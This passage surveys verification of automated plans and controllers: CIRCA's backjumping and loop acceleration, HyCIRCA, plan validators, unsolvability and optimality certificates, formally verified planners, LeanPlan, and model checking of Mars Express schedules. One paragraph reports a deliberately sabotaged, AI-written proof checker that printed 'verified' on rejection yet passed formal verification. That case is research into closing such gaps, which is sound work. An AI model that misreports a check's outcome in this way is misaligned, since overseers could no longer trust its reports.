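| Problem | Chronological backtracking | Backjumping |
|---|---|---|
| Cassini: warming up a backup | 143 steps back, 1.5 s | 58 jumps, 0.9 s |
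| Robot arm with complicated timing | 235 steps back, no solution after 20 minutes | 93 jumps, 4.9 s |
| Simpler robot arm, no safe controller exists | 90 steps back, about 0.5 s | 6 jumps, 0.085 s |

The larger robot-arm problem is the best evidence for the method, since nobody built it to defeat the heuristic. The gain was modest for Cassini, where both versions examined 66 states and backjumping saved only 0.6 seconds.

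### Fast loops inside slow processes

The verifier can also become the bottleneck. *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 2011) describes a vehicle on a long journey that must repeatedly steer around obstacles. Each correction is short and returns the vehicle to normal driving. While driving normally, the vehicle is also meant to send a message to its base within a certain time.

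Clocks can take infinitely many values, so verifiers for timed automata group these values into zones, each defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. This usually keeps the number of cases small. But in the vehicle's case, each correction changes the difference between the journey's clock and the others, so the verifier creates a new zone for every round. If a round takes at least 1 time unit and the journey takes 10,000, the verifier may have to follow the loop 10,000 times. This problem, called fragmentation, is common in controllers that focus on safety, because they often respond quickly to repeated threats while a slower process is under way.

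In the proposed solution, loop acceleration, the verifier looks for two states that lead to each other, a long process that runs in both, and another transition that must leave the loop by a deadline. It then replaces all the rounds with three cases: the first visit to the first state, the second state, and all later visits to the first state. This works because the loop's own clocks look the same on leaving, however many rounds came before. The verifier removes the upper limit on clocks that the loop does not reset, since the loop may have run for any length of time.

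On one spacecraft problem, planning took over 4,000 seconds without loop acceleration and 3.6 seconds with it. The planner made no wrong choices, so the whole difference came from the verifier. The first 56 of its 62 runs were fairly quick with or without acceleration, and the last six caused nearly all the delay. On another problem, a single check without acceleration took 164 seconds and returned an error trace of 20,002 states, almost all of it alternating between the same two states. With acceleration, the trace had six states and the whole planning problem took less than a tenth of a second.

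In 2011 the technique handled only loops of two states, not the networks of states that arise when several threats overlap. The team also had only an informal proof that the technique was correct, and a mistake in the verifier, unlike one in the heuristic, could make the check unsound.

### What the guarantee covers

A finished controller comes with this guarantee: from every starting state in the model, and for every order and timing of events that the model allows, the machine never enters a state marked as a failure. Musliner and Goldman describe such controllers as "correct by construction", provided that the model, the planner and the verifier are correct. For the guarantee to hold in the real world, the following must also be true:

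- The model lists every relevant feature of the world, every kind of failure and every event or process that could contribute to one.
- No process is ever faster than its stated minimum, and no test or action is ever slower than its stated maximum.
- The sensors can tell apart any states that require different actions, and what they report stays true until the action takes effect.
- Every action has an effect that the model lists. The 1995 version assumed that actions always succeed, while later versions allow several outcomes, such as an engine that may or may not start.
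- All starting states are safe, and no sudden event leads straight to failure, since the controller would have no time to react.

The condition on sensors is easy to overlook. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a controller that demolishes a building after checking sensors on its doors. Somebody could enter after the check but before the explosion. They solve this by putting the sensors in a ring around the building. If the ring is 20 metres away and nobody runs faster than 10 metres per second, a clear reading means nobody can enter for the next 2 seconds.

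Leaving a real threat out of the model is more serious than including events that can never happen. Impossible events make the planner do unnecessary work or miss a controller that would have been safe. But if a threat is missing, CIRCA can produce a controller that passes every check and still fails. The verifier cannot detect the omission because it uses the same model. Remote Agent's testers reduced this weakness with their second set of requirements.

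The guarantee also covers only safety, not whether the plan achieves its goal. Goldman, Bryce and colleagues (2018), in *HyCIRCA*, recall a model of an aircraft whose landing gear could fail, with no way to repair it or land safely without it. CIRCA quickly found a safe plan, which was never to take off.

### When no new controller is ready

If the planner is slow, the real-time side keeps running the old controller. The guarantee has no time limit, so the old controller can keep the machine safe for as long as its model remains accurate. In the robot-arm example, the arm puts parts of an unfamiliar shape on a nearby table while the planner works out how to pack them. When the table is full, the controller stops the conveyor.

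This only works if the machine can wait safely. A mobile robot can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying and eventually runs out of fuel. CIRCA's designers therefore require missions that can be divided into phases with no hard deadline for moving from one to the next. The machine may still miss an opportunity while it waits, such as a photograph it could take only at a certain time. To reduce this risk, the planner saves the first safe controller it finds and uses any remaining time to look for one that achieves more goals.

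CIRCA can also simplify the problem when time is short. A mission planner above the search decides which phase to work on first, and which threats and goals to include. Leaving out a threat can make the search much faster, but the resulting controller is then verified only against the threats that were included.

The original CIRCA returned nothing when no safe controller existed. A later version, Probabilistic CIRCA, drops the least likely paths to failure until the controller can pre-empt the rest, and estimates the remaining risk. It also adds tests to detect the dropped events if they happen. If the landing gear fails, for example, the aircraft switches to another controller and circles the airport while the planner looks for a solution. Unlike the previous controller under normal conditions, this fallback gives the planner only a limited time.

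### HyCIRCA: adding fuel, speed and distance

CIRCA's timed automata describe continuous processes only by how long they take. HyCIRCA, a 2016–2018 project by SIFT and Carnegie Mellon University for the US Air Force, added a second check that uses differential equations.

One of its examples is a firefighting drone with a low-fuel warning light. In the timed model, the drone fails if it has not started its emergency return within 20 time units of the warning. But the light comes on at a fixed fuel level, and how long the remaining fuel lasts depends mainly on the drone's speed. Fuel that lasts 20 units at one speed lasts only about 10 at twice that speed. A controller can therefore pass the timed check and still let the drone run out of fuel. The more detailed model can expose this mistake because it tracks position, speed and fuel.

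HyCIRCA runs the timed check first and passes only successful controllers to the second check, which takes more computation. The second check uses two Carnegie Mellon tools. dReach turns the question "can the controller reach a failure?" into a logical formula, and dReal checks whether the formula can be true. Exact answers cannot be computed in general for such equations, so dReal allows a small numerical error, δ. If dReal finds that failure is unreachable, that answer is still correct. If it reports a possible failure, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe by so small a margin that a change of size δ would make it unsafe. Engineers would probably want to reject the controller in either case.

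Unlike the timed check, the second check covers only executions with up to a chosen number of switches between modes and up to a chosen time in each mode. It would miss a failure that needs one more switch. Methods for automated cars, which also have to deal with continuous motion, similarly restrict their proofs to a short period of time.

Goldman and colleagues had planned to run the second check on partial controllers, as CIRCA does with the timed check, but dReal was too slow, so they ran it only on controllers that had already passed the timed check. They did extend backjumping to dReal's error traces. In their test problem, a driver decides to drive downtown, then decides to make a phone call and listen to a podcast on the way. If the drive turns out to be impossible, the planner should return directly to the decision to drive. dReal slowed down on this problem because the phone call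 and the podcast could happen at almost any time, which left many combinations to check. The team added random sampling, which found specific failures faster.

The project also improved goal checking, because CIRCA could previously accept a controller that reached its goal and then lost it. In one test, the planner's first controller achieved the goal at once but left a "trap" in place that later undid it. The new check detected this and sent the search back to the first state, where the planner chose to disarm the trap first. The check runs only on complete controllers, because the planner may still extend a partial one to reach the goal.

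Goldman and colleagues do not settle how cautious the timed model should be. An optimistic model lets more unsafe controllers through to the second check, which needs a computationally demanding run of dReal for each one. If the model is pessimistic, CIRCA rejects some controllers before the second check, even though the differential equations would have shown them to be safe.

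## Competition planners: evidence for valid plans, optimal plans and unsolvable tasks

CIRCA's designers wrote its planner and verifier to work together. The planners in the International Planning Competition, which started in 1998, come from many research groups, and the organisers have to judge the planners' answers without relying on how each planner works. The organisers write the tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which puts the available actions in one file and the objects, starting state and goal in another.

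A planner may answer that a particular plan works, that no cheaper plan exists, or that the task has no plan at all. Anyone can test a plan by simulating it, but the other two answers are about every possible plan, so no single plan can confirm them. For years, competition organisers used workarounds. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) describes how they computed the lowest costs in advance with solvers written for one domain, or proved limits on paper. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) reports that the first competition for unsolvable tasks discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task there as unsolvable.

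### Simulating a plan

The standard validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed in the early 2000s. It can check plans for any PDDL task, whereas the Remote Agent oracle was built for one spacecraft. For a classical plan, VAL runs the same precondition and goal tests as in the warehouse robot example. It can apply the airlock rule only if the task description includes that rule.

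In a temporal plan, each action has a start time and a duration. The validator lists the moments when actions start or end and applies the effects due at each one. Between these moments, it checks the conditions that must hold throughout an action.

In PDDL, an action cannot rely on a fact that becomes true at the same moment, so the validator needs a tolerance, the smallest gap that counts as a difference in time. For example, a plan might open an airlock's outer door at 4.005 seconds, relying on the inner door having finished closing at 4.000 seconds. The plan passes with a tolerance of 0.001 seconds but fails with 0.01 seconds, because the two events then count as simultaneous. The right setting depends on how precisely the real robot can time its actions, which the plan does not specify.

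Continuous effects, such as a draining battery, also make validation harder. Suppose the robot must keep its charge above 20%, and during a five-minute drive the charge is 30 − 10*t* + 2*t*² percent after *t* minutes, because a solar panel gradually makes up for the motor's consumption. A validator that tested only the start and end of the drive would accept the plan, since the charge is 30% at both, but halfway through it drops to 17.5%. To detect this, the validator has to solve 30 − 10*t* + 2*t*² = 20, which shows that the charge is below the limit from about 1.4 to 3.6 minutes. For more complicated curves it may only find approximate solutions, so its result is unreliable when a plan barely meets a limit. HyCIRCA's second check had the same problem with narrow safety margins.

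### Proving the validator correct

A validator is also a program, and a bug can make it accept an invalid plan. Checkers for logic solvers do a similar job, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three of them that could make them accept false results. Philipp also had AI agents write new checkers with formal proofs of correctness. A deliberately sabotaged version of one of these printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, yet it still passed formal verification because the formal proof covered the checking but not the printing of the verdict. Philipp's agents then extended the proof to cover that step.

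In 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich proved a plan validator correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. A mistake in the validator's formal definition of a valid plan would undermine the proof, so they also proved some basic facts about the definition, such as that a well-formed action always leads from one valid state to another. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2021) reuses this definition.

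A plan can also come with its own proof. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) translates PDDL tasks and plans into Agda, a programming language in which a function's type can state exactly what the function must achieve. Each plan becomes a function whose type describes the situation before and after the plan runs. Agda accepts the function only with a complete proof that the plan leads from the first situation to the second.

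In one example, blocks *a* and *b* lie on a table, and the plan picks up *a* and puts it on *b*. The action "put *x* on *y*" requires *x* and *y* to be different, so no one can prove that a plan is correct if it puts a block on itself. Every fact in a state has a plus or a minus sign, and a state is invalid if it gives the same fact both signs. Agda can also turn the function into a program for a robot. This removes the risk of checking one version of a plan and running another, but the user has to trust the translation into a program.

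### Showing that no plan exists

If a planner finds no plan, it may have shown that there is none, or it may have a bug. Eriksson and colleagues designed certificates that let a separate program check this answer. A certificate describes a set *S* of states that meets three conditions:

1. The starting state is in *S*.
2. No goal state is in *S*.
3. Every action that is allowed in a state in *S* leads to a state in *S*.

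Any plan would have to start inside *S* and end outside it, but by the third condition no action leads out. So if a certificate exists, the task has no plan. Every unsolvable task also has a certificate, because the set of all states reachable from the start is one.

The robot's airlock gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose the robot starts with both doors closed and the goal is to have both open. Let *S* be the set of all states in which at least one door is closed. The starting state is in *S* and no goal state is. Only two actions need checking for the third condition, because no others open a door. "Open outer door" requires the inner door to be closed and leaves it closed, so the next state is in *S*. The same reasoning applies to "open inner door", so the certificate is valid.

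If the preconditions of "open outer door" mistakenly omitted the inner door, the third condition would fail, because the robot could open the inner door and then the outer one, and so leave *S*.

The goal in this example is to break the safety rule, so the certificate proves that no plan starting from any state in *S* breaks it. Raimondi and colleagues searched for rover plans that broke a flight rule, but their search could not prove that no such plan existed.

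The robot's model has 20 facts, so *S* contains 786,432 of its 1,048,576 states. A planner can describe them all with the formula "inner door closed or outer door closed" instead of listing them. To check the third condition, the verifier builds a second formula for each action, linking the state before the action to the state after it. It then tests whether "the state before is in *S*" and this second formula together imply "the state after is in *S*". Such tests can take exponential time for arbitrary formulas, but Eriksson and colleagues show that they take polynomial time for some restricted kinds. One kind is made up of conditions with at most two parts each, like the formula about the doors. Another is the binary decision diagram, a graph that can represent a large set of states compactly.

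Planners often rule out different groups of states for different reasons, which makes a single formula awkward. In 2018, Eriksson and colleagues introduced a proof system that combines such arguments to show, step by step, that sets of states are "dead", meaning that no plan can include any state in them. The rules, such as the rule that every subset of a dead set is dead, are simple and need to be proved only once. For each task, the verifier only has to check that the planner applied the rules correctly and that its statements about particular sets are true.

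In their 2017 experiments, Eriksson and colleagues found that producing certificates added a tolerable amount of work. Checking them took a lot of computation but was still practical.

### Showing that no cheaper plan exists

Unsolvability certificates can also prove that a plan is optimal, meaning that no cheaper plan exists. If the planner has found a plan of cost 12, Mugdan and colleagues add a cost limit of 11 to the task and certify that the new task is unsolvable. This can take far more work than finding the plan. Suppose a planner must turn on 20 lights, each with its own switch. With a good heuristic, it finds the best plan after examining 20 states. To prove that 19 actions are not enough, it must examine 1,048,555 states, because the heuristic does not detect most of the dead ends that the limit creates. The step that adds the limit is also unverified, so a bug there would go unnoticed.

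Their other method extends the proof system to costs. Suppose a non-goal state allows two actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 2. The other costs 4 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 5. Reaching the goal from the first state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. By repeating such steps, the planner can derive a lower limit on the cost of reaching the goal from the starting state. If this limit equals the cost of the plan it found, the plan is optimal.

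Mugdan and colleagues tested both methods on competition tasks. The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the verifier four hours for each certificate. The budget method handled only tasks in which every action costs 1.

| Method and heuristic | Tasks solved without certificates | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof system, no heuristic | 700 | 620 | 607 |
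| Proof system, *h*max | 793 | 652 | 558 |
| Budget, *h*max | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| Budget, merge-and-shrink | 549 | 339 | 316 |

Planning took about ten times as long on average with the proof system. The *h*max heuristic, which simplifies the task by assuming that facts never become false again, helped the planner solve more tasks but made the certificates larger, because the planner has to justify every state that the heuristic let it skip. All the optimality certificates that the verifier finished checking were correct.

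Four hours is too long for most run-time checks, but a machine can usually act safely without proof that its plan is optimal. A proof of unsolvability is more useful, for example before the machine abandons a goal.

### Logging the proof during the search

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) aim to make optimality certificates work for more kinds of planner in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*. Their proofs consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities whose variables are all 0 or 1. These suit planning because they can express facts and costs. A proof derives new constraints from old ones by simple rules, such as dividing and rounding up. For example, 2*x* + 2*y* ≥ 3 gives *x* + *y* ≥ 2, because *x* and *y* are whole numbers.

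The certificate resembles the one for unsolvable tasks, but each element of the set is now a state together with the cost of reaching it. Take the person who has to get the keys, unlock the door and exit, and suppose that each action costs 1. To show that no plan costs less than 3, the certificate can use this set:

| State | Costs included |
|---|---|
| Inside, no keys, door locked | 0 or more |
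| Inside, has keys, door locked | 1 or more |
| Inside, has keys, door unlocked | 2 or more |
| Outside, has keys | 3 or more |

The set includes the starting state at cost 0. Every allowed action adds 1 to the cost and either leads to the next row or keeps the state unchanged, so the result is always in the set. The set contains the goal only at a cost of 3 or more, which proves that the three-step plan is optimal.

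This proof depends on "exit" requiring an unlocked door. In the faulty model, where "exit" lacks this precondition, the person can reach the goal at cost 2, and a correct certificate would prove that walking through the locked door is optimal.

Dold and colleagues show how A\*, a widely used search method, can write such a certificate while it runs. For each state, A\* adds the cost of reaching it to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, the first plan A\* returns is optimal. By then, A\* has explored every state whose sum is lower than the plan's cost.

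The certificate covers the explored states with the costs at which A\* reached them. For all other states, the heuristic has to supply a proof that a plan through them could not be cheaper than the one found. The final cost is not available until the search ends, so the planner writes placeholders for it and fills them in afterward. The verifier checks only the resulting proof, so its result does not depend on A\* or the heuristic being correct.

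Dold and colleagues argue mathematically that logging slows A\* by at most a constant factor for the heuristics they study, but they give no running times, so it is unclear how large the factor is in practice. The nearest measurements come from MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tests a solver that writes proofs for the same proof checker, VeriPB. The median slowdown from logging was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. With logging, the solver failed on six of the 701 problems it could solve without it. Checking the proofs took too long for practical use.

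VeriPB now has a formally verified part, CakePB (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026, *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*). *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, June 2026) formalizes the mathematics by Dold and colleagues in Isabelle. It proves that a valid certificate guarantees the lower limit, and that a finished A\* search yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote the proofs, most of them with little human help.

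### Why some certificates must be long

The researchers call these methods efficient because a program can check a certificate in time polynomial in the sizes of the task and the certificate. The certificate may still be enormous.

Complexity theory gives a reason why certificates for unsolvable tasks cannot always be short. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a planning task is unsolvable is PSPACE-complete, meaning every problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into this one.

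If every unsolvable task had a short certificate, deciding unsolvability would be in NP, and so would every other problem in PSPACE. The two classes would then be equal, because everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe they differ, although nobody has proved it.

The same argument applies to proofs that no lower-cost plan exists, and to plans themselves, since some tasks have only exponentially long plans. But the argument concerns the worst case, and many tasks have short certificates, such as the single-line certificate for the airlock task.

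### Verifying the planner instead

Abdulaziz and Kurz see this limit as a reason to verify the planner's code once instead of certifying each answer. They chose planning by SAT, which uses a logical formula to represent whether a plan of at most *h* steps exists. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and any it finds describe a plan. If there are none, no plan of at most *h* steps exists, and the planner can try a larger *h*.

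The formula has a variable for each fact and each action at each step. For example, if the robot opens the outer door at step 5, one part requires the inner door to be closed at step 5, and another requires the outer door to be open at step 6. Other parts ensure that facts change only when an action changes them.

Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle that their program produces the right formula and correctly translates solutions back into plans. The program has about 1,200 lines, and the proof about 17,500. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the task, and the result also depends on the SAT solver.

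They compared their program with Madagascar, an established SAT planner, and found at least 24 cases in which Madagascar's formula had no solution even though a plan of the required length existed. VAL could not have found this bug, because it can only check plans that a planner returns.

The verified program was about ten times slower than Madagascar at producing formulas, and it often ran out of memory because it built the whole formula before writing any of it. In a transport domain, the SAT solver Kissat found solutions to 78 of Madagascar's formulas but only two of the verified program's. When the verified program finished, however, Kissat solved its formulas considerably faster than Madagascar's.

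Verifying the planner avoids long certificates, but programmers have to extend the proof whenever they add an optimisation. A certificate checker can stay the same while the planner changes. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) combines the two approaches. A verified program translates a temporal task into timed automata, the state machines with clocks that CIRCA also used. A fast, unverified model checker then searches them and produces a certificate, which a second verified program checks, so a bug in the model checker cannot lead to a false proof of unsolvability.

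### LeanPlan: proving a heuristic once per domain

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write heuristics for optimal planning, along with proofs that they are admissible. Language models had already written heuristics that found plans quickly, but without a proof of admissibility, A\* might return a suboptimal plan. Testing cannot prove admissibility because an admissible heuristic must never overestimate in any reachable state of any task, including tasks much larger than those tested.

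LeanPlan uses Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol receives the domain and some training tasks. It writes a heuristic *h*, tests it and revises it. It also has to prove two statements:

- *h*(*s*) = 0 for every reachable goal state *s*.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever action *a*, with cost *c*(*a*), leads from a reachable state *s* to *s*′.

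The second statement implies that no action can lower the estimate by more than the action's cost. The estimate must reach zero by the end of a plan, so at the start it cannot exceed the cost of the whole plan, which makes the heuristic admissible.

For example, the heuristic for Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers, counts two actions for each waiting passenger, who must get in and out, and one for each passenger already in the lift. It adds one for each floor, other than the current one, where the lift still has to pick up or drop off somebody. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 2 = 4. The best plan also has four actions: go to floor 2, let the passenger in, go to floor 3 and let the passenger out.

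A separate program accepts or rejects the agent's work. It rejects files that add new axioms or skip a proof, and has Lean check everything again. It also requires the heuristic to be useful, since one that always returns zero would be admissible too. With the new heuristic, LeanPlan must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and explore fewer states on the tasks that both solve.

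Some proofs depend on assumptions about a domain's tasks, such as that no two blocks rest directly on the same block. The agent writes these assumptions as yes/no tests, which LeanPlan runs before each search. If a task fails a test, LeanPlan does not use the heuristic. The tests revealed that a competition task mistakenly allowed a robot to move onto an occupied tile.

Pereira and colleagues compared the two planners on ten competition domains and three new ones that could not have been in the language model's public training data. Each planner had 300 seconds of processor time per task.

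| Tasks | Solved by LeanPlan | Solved by Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900 tasks) | 281 | 221 |
| Three new domains (270 tasks) | 67 | 51 |
| Total (1,170 tasks) | 348 | 272 |

Much of the difference came from Spanner, a domain in which a worker walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. The generated heuristic detects when too few spanners are left ahead of the worker, and LeanPlan solved 72 Spanner tasks while Scorpion solved 30. Excluding Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 competition tasks and Scorpion 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains. LeanPlan's advantage was largest on tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, of which it solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

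Writing a heuristic and its proof took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. Lean checks the proof in advance, so the proof adds nothing to LeanPlan's running time. The proofs also cover the search itself and most of the preparation. Without a useful heuristic, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's, but it solved almost as many tasks.

The guarantee does not cover unsolvable tasks. LeanPlan represents infinite cost as 2^40, about a trillion, so the proof shows only that the states it discards have no plan with a cost below that. If the search finds no plan, LeanPlan reports only that, and does not claim that none exists. It also accepts only tasks in which every action has a cost of 1.

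Users still have to trust Lean itself, the parser and the definitions that express PDDL in Lean. As an extra precaution, Pereira and colleagues ran VAL on every plan, and it accepted them all.

The tests that run before each search can also be too strict. In one of the new domains, about moving water between tanks, LeanPlan rejected three tasks because they violated the heuristic's assumptions, although Scorpion solved one of them. A planning system that needs an answer every time could switch to a standard heuristic in such cases.

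## MrSPOCK: model checking flexible schedules for Mars Express

VAL can simulate a temporal plan because the plan gives every action an exact start time and duration. A spacecraft often cannot keep to exact times, because nobody knows exactly how long a transmission or an instrument's warm-up will take. Some planners therefore give each activity a range of start and end times, and the executive picks the exact times during execution. Amedeo Cesta's group at Italy's National Research Council, with colleagues at three universities, used model checking to test such flexible plans. The work grew out of MrSPOCK, a planner the group had built for Mars Express, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe that has orbited Mars since late 2003.

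### Plans made of timelines

MrSPOCK is a timeline-based planner, like Remote Agent's, so its plans consist of parallel timelines, each showing the successive states of one part of the system. The domain model lists the possible states, how long each may last and which may follow it. These are the rules for the spacecraft's operating mode:

| Mode | Duration in minutes | Possible next modes |
|---|---|---|
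| Pointing at Earth | 1 or more | Communication, maintenance, turning |
| Communication | 60 or more | Pointing at Earth, maintenance, turning |
| Science | 36 to 68 | Turning |
| Maintenance | 90 | Pointing at Earth, communication |
| Turning | 30 | Pointing at Earth, communication, science |

Other timelines record the spacecraft's position in its orbit and the hours when each ground station is available, which the planner cannot influence. Constraints called synchronizations link the timelines. Science must take place during a pericentre passage, when the spacecraft is closest to Mars. Maintenance must coincide with an apocentre passage, when it is farthest away, and communication must fall within a ground station's available hours.

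A flexible timeline replaces exact times with ranges. Cialdea Mayer, Orlandini and Umbrico, in *Planning and Execution with Flexible Timelines*, give the example of a satellite that points at Earth until some time between 23 and 28, turns for exactly 30 time units, and then does science for 45 to 58 units, ending between 100 and 110. In whole time units, there are 6 × 11 = 66 ways to choose the two flexible end times. Six of these make the science too short. For example, if the turn ends at 58 and the science at 100, the science lasts only 42 units. The other 60 are valid schedules, and simulating one of them gives no information about the rest.

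The number of schedules grows quickly with the number of flexible activities. If ten activities can each take anywhere from 120 to 130 seconds, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion, combinations of durations in whole seconds.

### How MrSPOCK searches

Two ESA teams, one responsible for science and one for operating the spacecraft, plan the mission together. They start with a three-month plan and refine it in stages to a one-week plan, which they turn into executable commands every two days. MrSPOCK produces a first outline of the three-month plan, so that the teams need fewer rounds of negotiation. ESA staff first received MrSPOCK in May 2008.

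Besides the synchronizations, a plan has to meet requirements such as these:

- Two to five orbits must separate one maintenance session from the next.
- The ground needs four hours to send commands in every 24, in one block or two.
- The transmitter must stay off at certain times, for example during eclipses and turns.

In *Looking for MrSPOCK*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues describe a two-part search. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and randomly alters candidate solutions, places science and maintenance. Each candidate is a row of zeros and ones, with a digit for each pericentre and apocentre. A one means science at a pericentre or maintenance at an apocentre. A greedy procedure, which makes choices in sequence without revising them, then turns the row into a full plan. It fills the gaps with communication, and can replace a science session with communication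 if the next block for sending commands would otherwise come too late.

A plan's score combines four penalties, which cover pericentres without science, unused capacity to send data to Earth, and irregular or late blocks for receiving commands. Planning ten days took about 20 minutes with 20 candidates and 20 generations. The final score was 11% to 17% better than the best in the first generation.

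### A bug in the optimiser

MrSPOCK's domain model omits the rule about orbits between maintenance sessions. The group found such rules awkward to express in the model, so they had the solver enforce them instead. A plan could therefore satisfy the whole domain model and still be unacceptable to ESA.

*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes checking MrSPOCK's plans with two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL. A program translated the domain model and the plan in minutes at most, whereas modelling Remote Agent's executive by hand took weeks. The plans covered one to ten days and contained 45 to 335 activities. UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV because it has built-in clocks and generates states only as it needs them.

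The check showed that MrSPOCK could produce plans that broke the maintenance rule. The model checker's trace led the group to a subtle bug in the optimisation, which they fixed by changing some parameters. Finding the bug required checking plans against a requirement from outside the domain model, like those that Remote Agent's testers added. Changing parameters doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will never break the rule again, which is a reason to keep checking each new plan.

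All these plans had fixed times. For flexible plans, the group used test problems based on the Mars Express mission.

### Consistent but not controllable

A flexible plan is consistent if at least one choice of times satisfies every constraint. Cesta and colleagues first proposed using a model checker to test for consistency, but this test is too weak if the executive does not control some of the times. Requiring every combination of times to work would be too strict, because it would reject a plan over bad choices that the executive can avoid.

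A plan might have two activities, a transmission and a camera warm-up. The transmission starts at minute 0 and ends between minutes 20 and 30, at a time the executive cannot influence or predict. The warm-up takes exactly 10 minutes, and the executive decides when to start it. The warm-up must end within 2 minutes of the end of the transmission, before or after.

| Transmission ends at minute | Warm-up must start between minutes |
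|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 12 |
| 25 | 13 and 17 |
| 30 | 18 and 22 |

The plan is consistent. If the transmission ends at minute 25 and the warm-up starts at minute 15, both end together, and a simulator that tried these times would accept the plan. The warm-up has a suitable start time for every possible end of the transmission. But the executive must decide by minute 12 whether to start the warm-up, and until minute 20 it can detect only that the transmission is still running. Starting by minute 12 makes the camera ready by minute 22, at least 8 minutes early if the transmission lasts until minute 30. Starting later makes the camera ready too late if the transmission ends at minute 20.

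A plan is dynamically controllable if the executive has a strategy that satisfies every constraint, however long the uncontrollable activities take, and that relies only on what has already happened. To state this formally, let *p* be one possible set of times for all the uncontrollable events, and let *S*ₚ be the schedule that strategy *S* produces in that case. Every *S*ₚ must satisfy all the constraints. In addition, for any two cases *p* and *q* and any event *x* that the executive controls:

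*S*ₚ{≺*x*} = *S*_q{≺*x*} ⇒ *S*ₚ(*x*) = *S*_q(*x*)

Here *S*ₚ(*x*) is the time of *x*, and *S*ₚ{≺*x*} gives the times of all uncontrollable events before *x*. If two executions have looked the same so far, the executive must act the same way in both. The camera plan fails this condition because it needs different start times before any event has distinguished the cases.

Suppose the camera instead had to be ready 8 to 12 minutes after the transmission ended. No fixed start time would work, since the camera would have to be ready by minute 32 if the transmission ended as early as possible, but no earlier than minute 38 if it ended as late as possible. But the executive could wait for the transmission to end and then start the warm-up, so this plan is dynamically controllable.

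### The plan as a game

Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, test dynamic controllability by treating execution as a game between the executive and its environment. They use timed game automata, which are timed automata, like CIRCA's, with each transition marked as controllable or uncontrollable. A program builds the model from the plan and the domain rules:

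1. Each timeline in the plan becomes an automaton with one location for each step. A clock allows it to move to the next step only within the planned range of times.
2. Each state variable, such as the operating mode, becomes an automaton with one location for each possible value. A clock of its own enforces the limits on duration.
3. An observer automaton starts in a location called "OK". It moves to "error", which it can never leave, if a variable's value differs from the plan or a synchronization fails.

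The model checker UPPAAL-TIGA then determines whether the executive can always reach the end of the plan without the observer entering "error". The query is *control: A [not monitor.ERR U plan.Goal]*, where A means "on all paths" and U means "until".

*Planning Robust Temporal Plans*, by Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues, uses the same tool to create plans and explains how it works. The tool first searches forward for one execution that reaches the goal safely. It then works backward to find earlier situations from which the executive can force a success. If these include the starting situation, the plan passes. Otherwise, the tool resumes the forward search. The result is a set of rules, such as waiting while a clock reads 2 or less and then taking the next picture.

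If the executive has no winning strategy, UPPAAL-TIGA returns one for the environment. For the camera plan, this strategy could be to let the transmission run until minute 30 if the warm-up has started by minute 12, and otherwise to end it at minute 20. Engineers can use the strategy to work out which constraint to relax.

Specialised algorithms can test dynamic controllability in polynomial time under some simplifying assumptions, while general model checking is PSPACE-complete. With a model checker, however, engineers can add other requirements to the same check. The model checker is also independent of the planner and needs only the domain rules and the finished plan.

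### How long the check takes

For the first experiments in *Flexible Plan Verification* (2009), Cesta, Finzi and colleagues took fixed plans with 10, 20 or 35 time points and replaced 3 to 18 of the points with ranges. The average checking time was between 35 and 52 milliseconds in every configuration. Some plans were not controllable, because a plan with only a few flexible points may be unable to absorb an earlier delay.

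The 2010 experiments used a more realistic problem, in which a spacecraft orbiting a planet carried up to two instruments. Each instrument had to warm up, collect data and turn off, and only one could be active at a time. Each activity took about two minutes, plus up to 5 or 10 seconds in the flexible versions. The researchers varied how many of the three activities ended at a time the executive could not control. The plans covered 3 to 10 days. The table gives the checking times for the least and most demanding settings.

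| Plan | Fixed durations, all controllable | Up to 10 extra seconds, none controllable |
|---|---|---|
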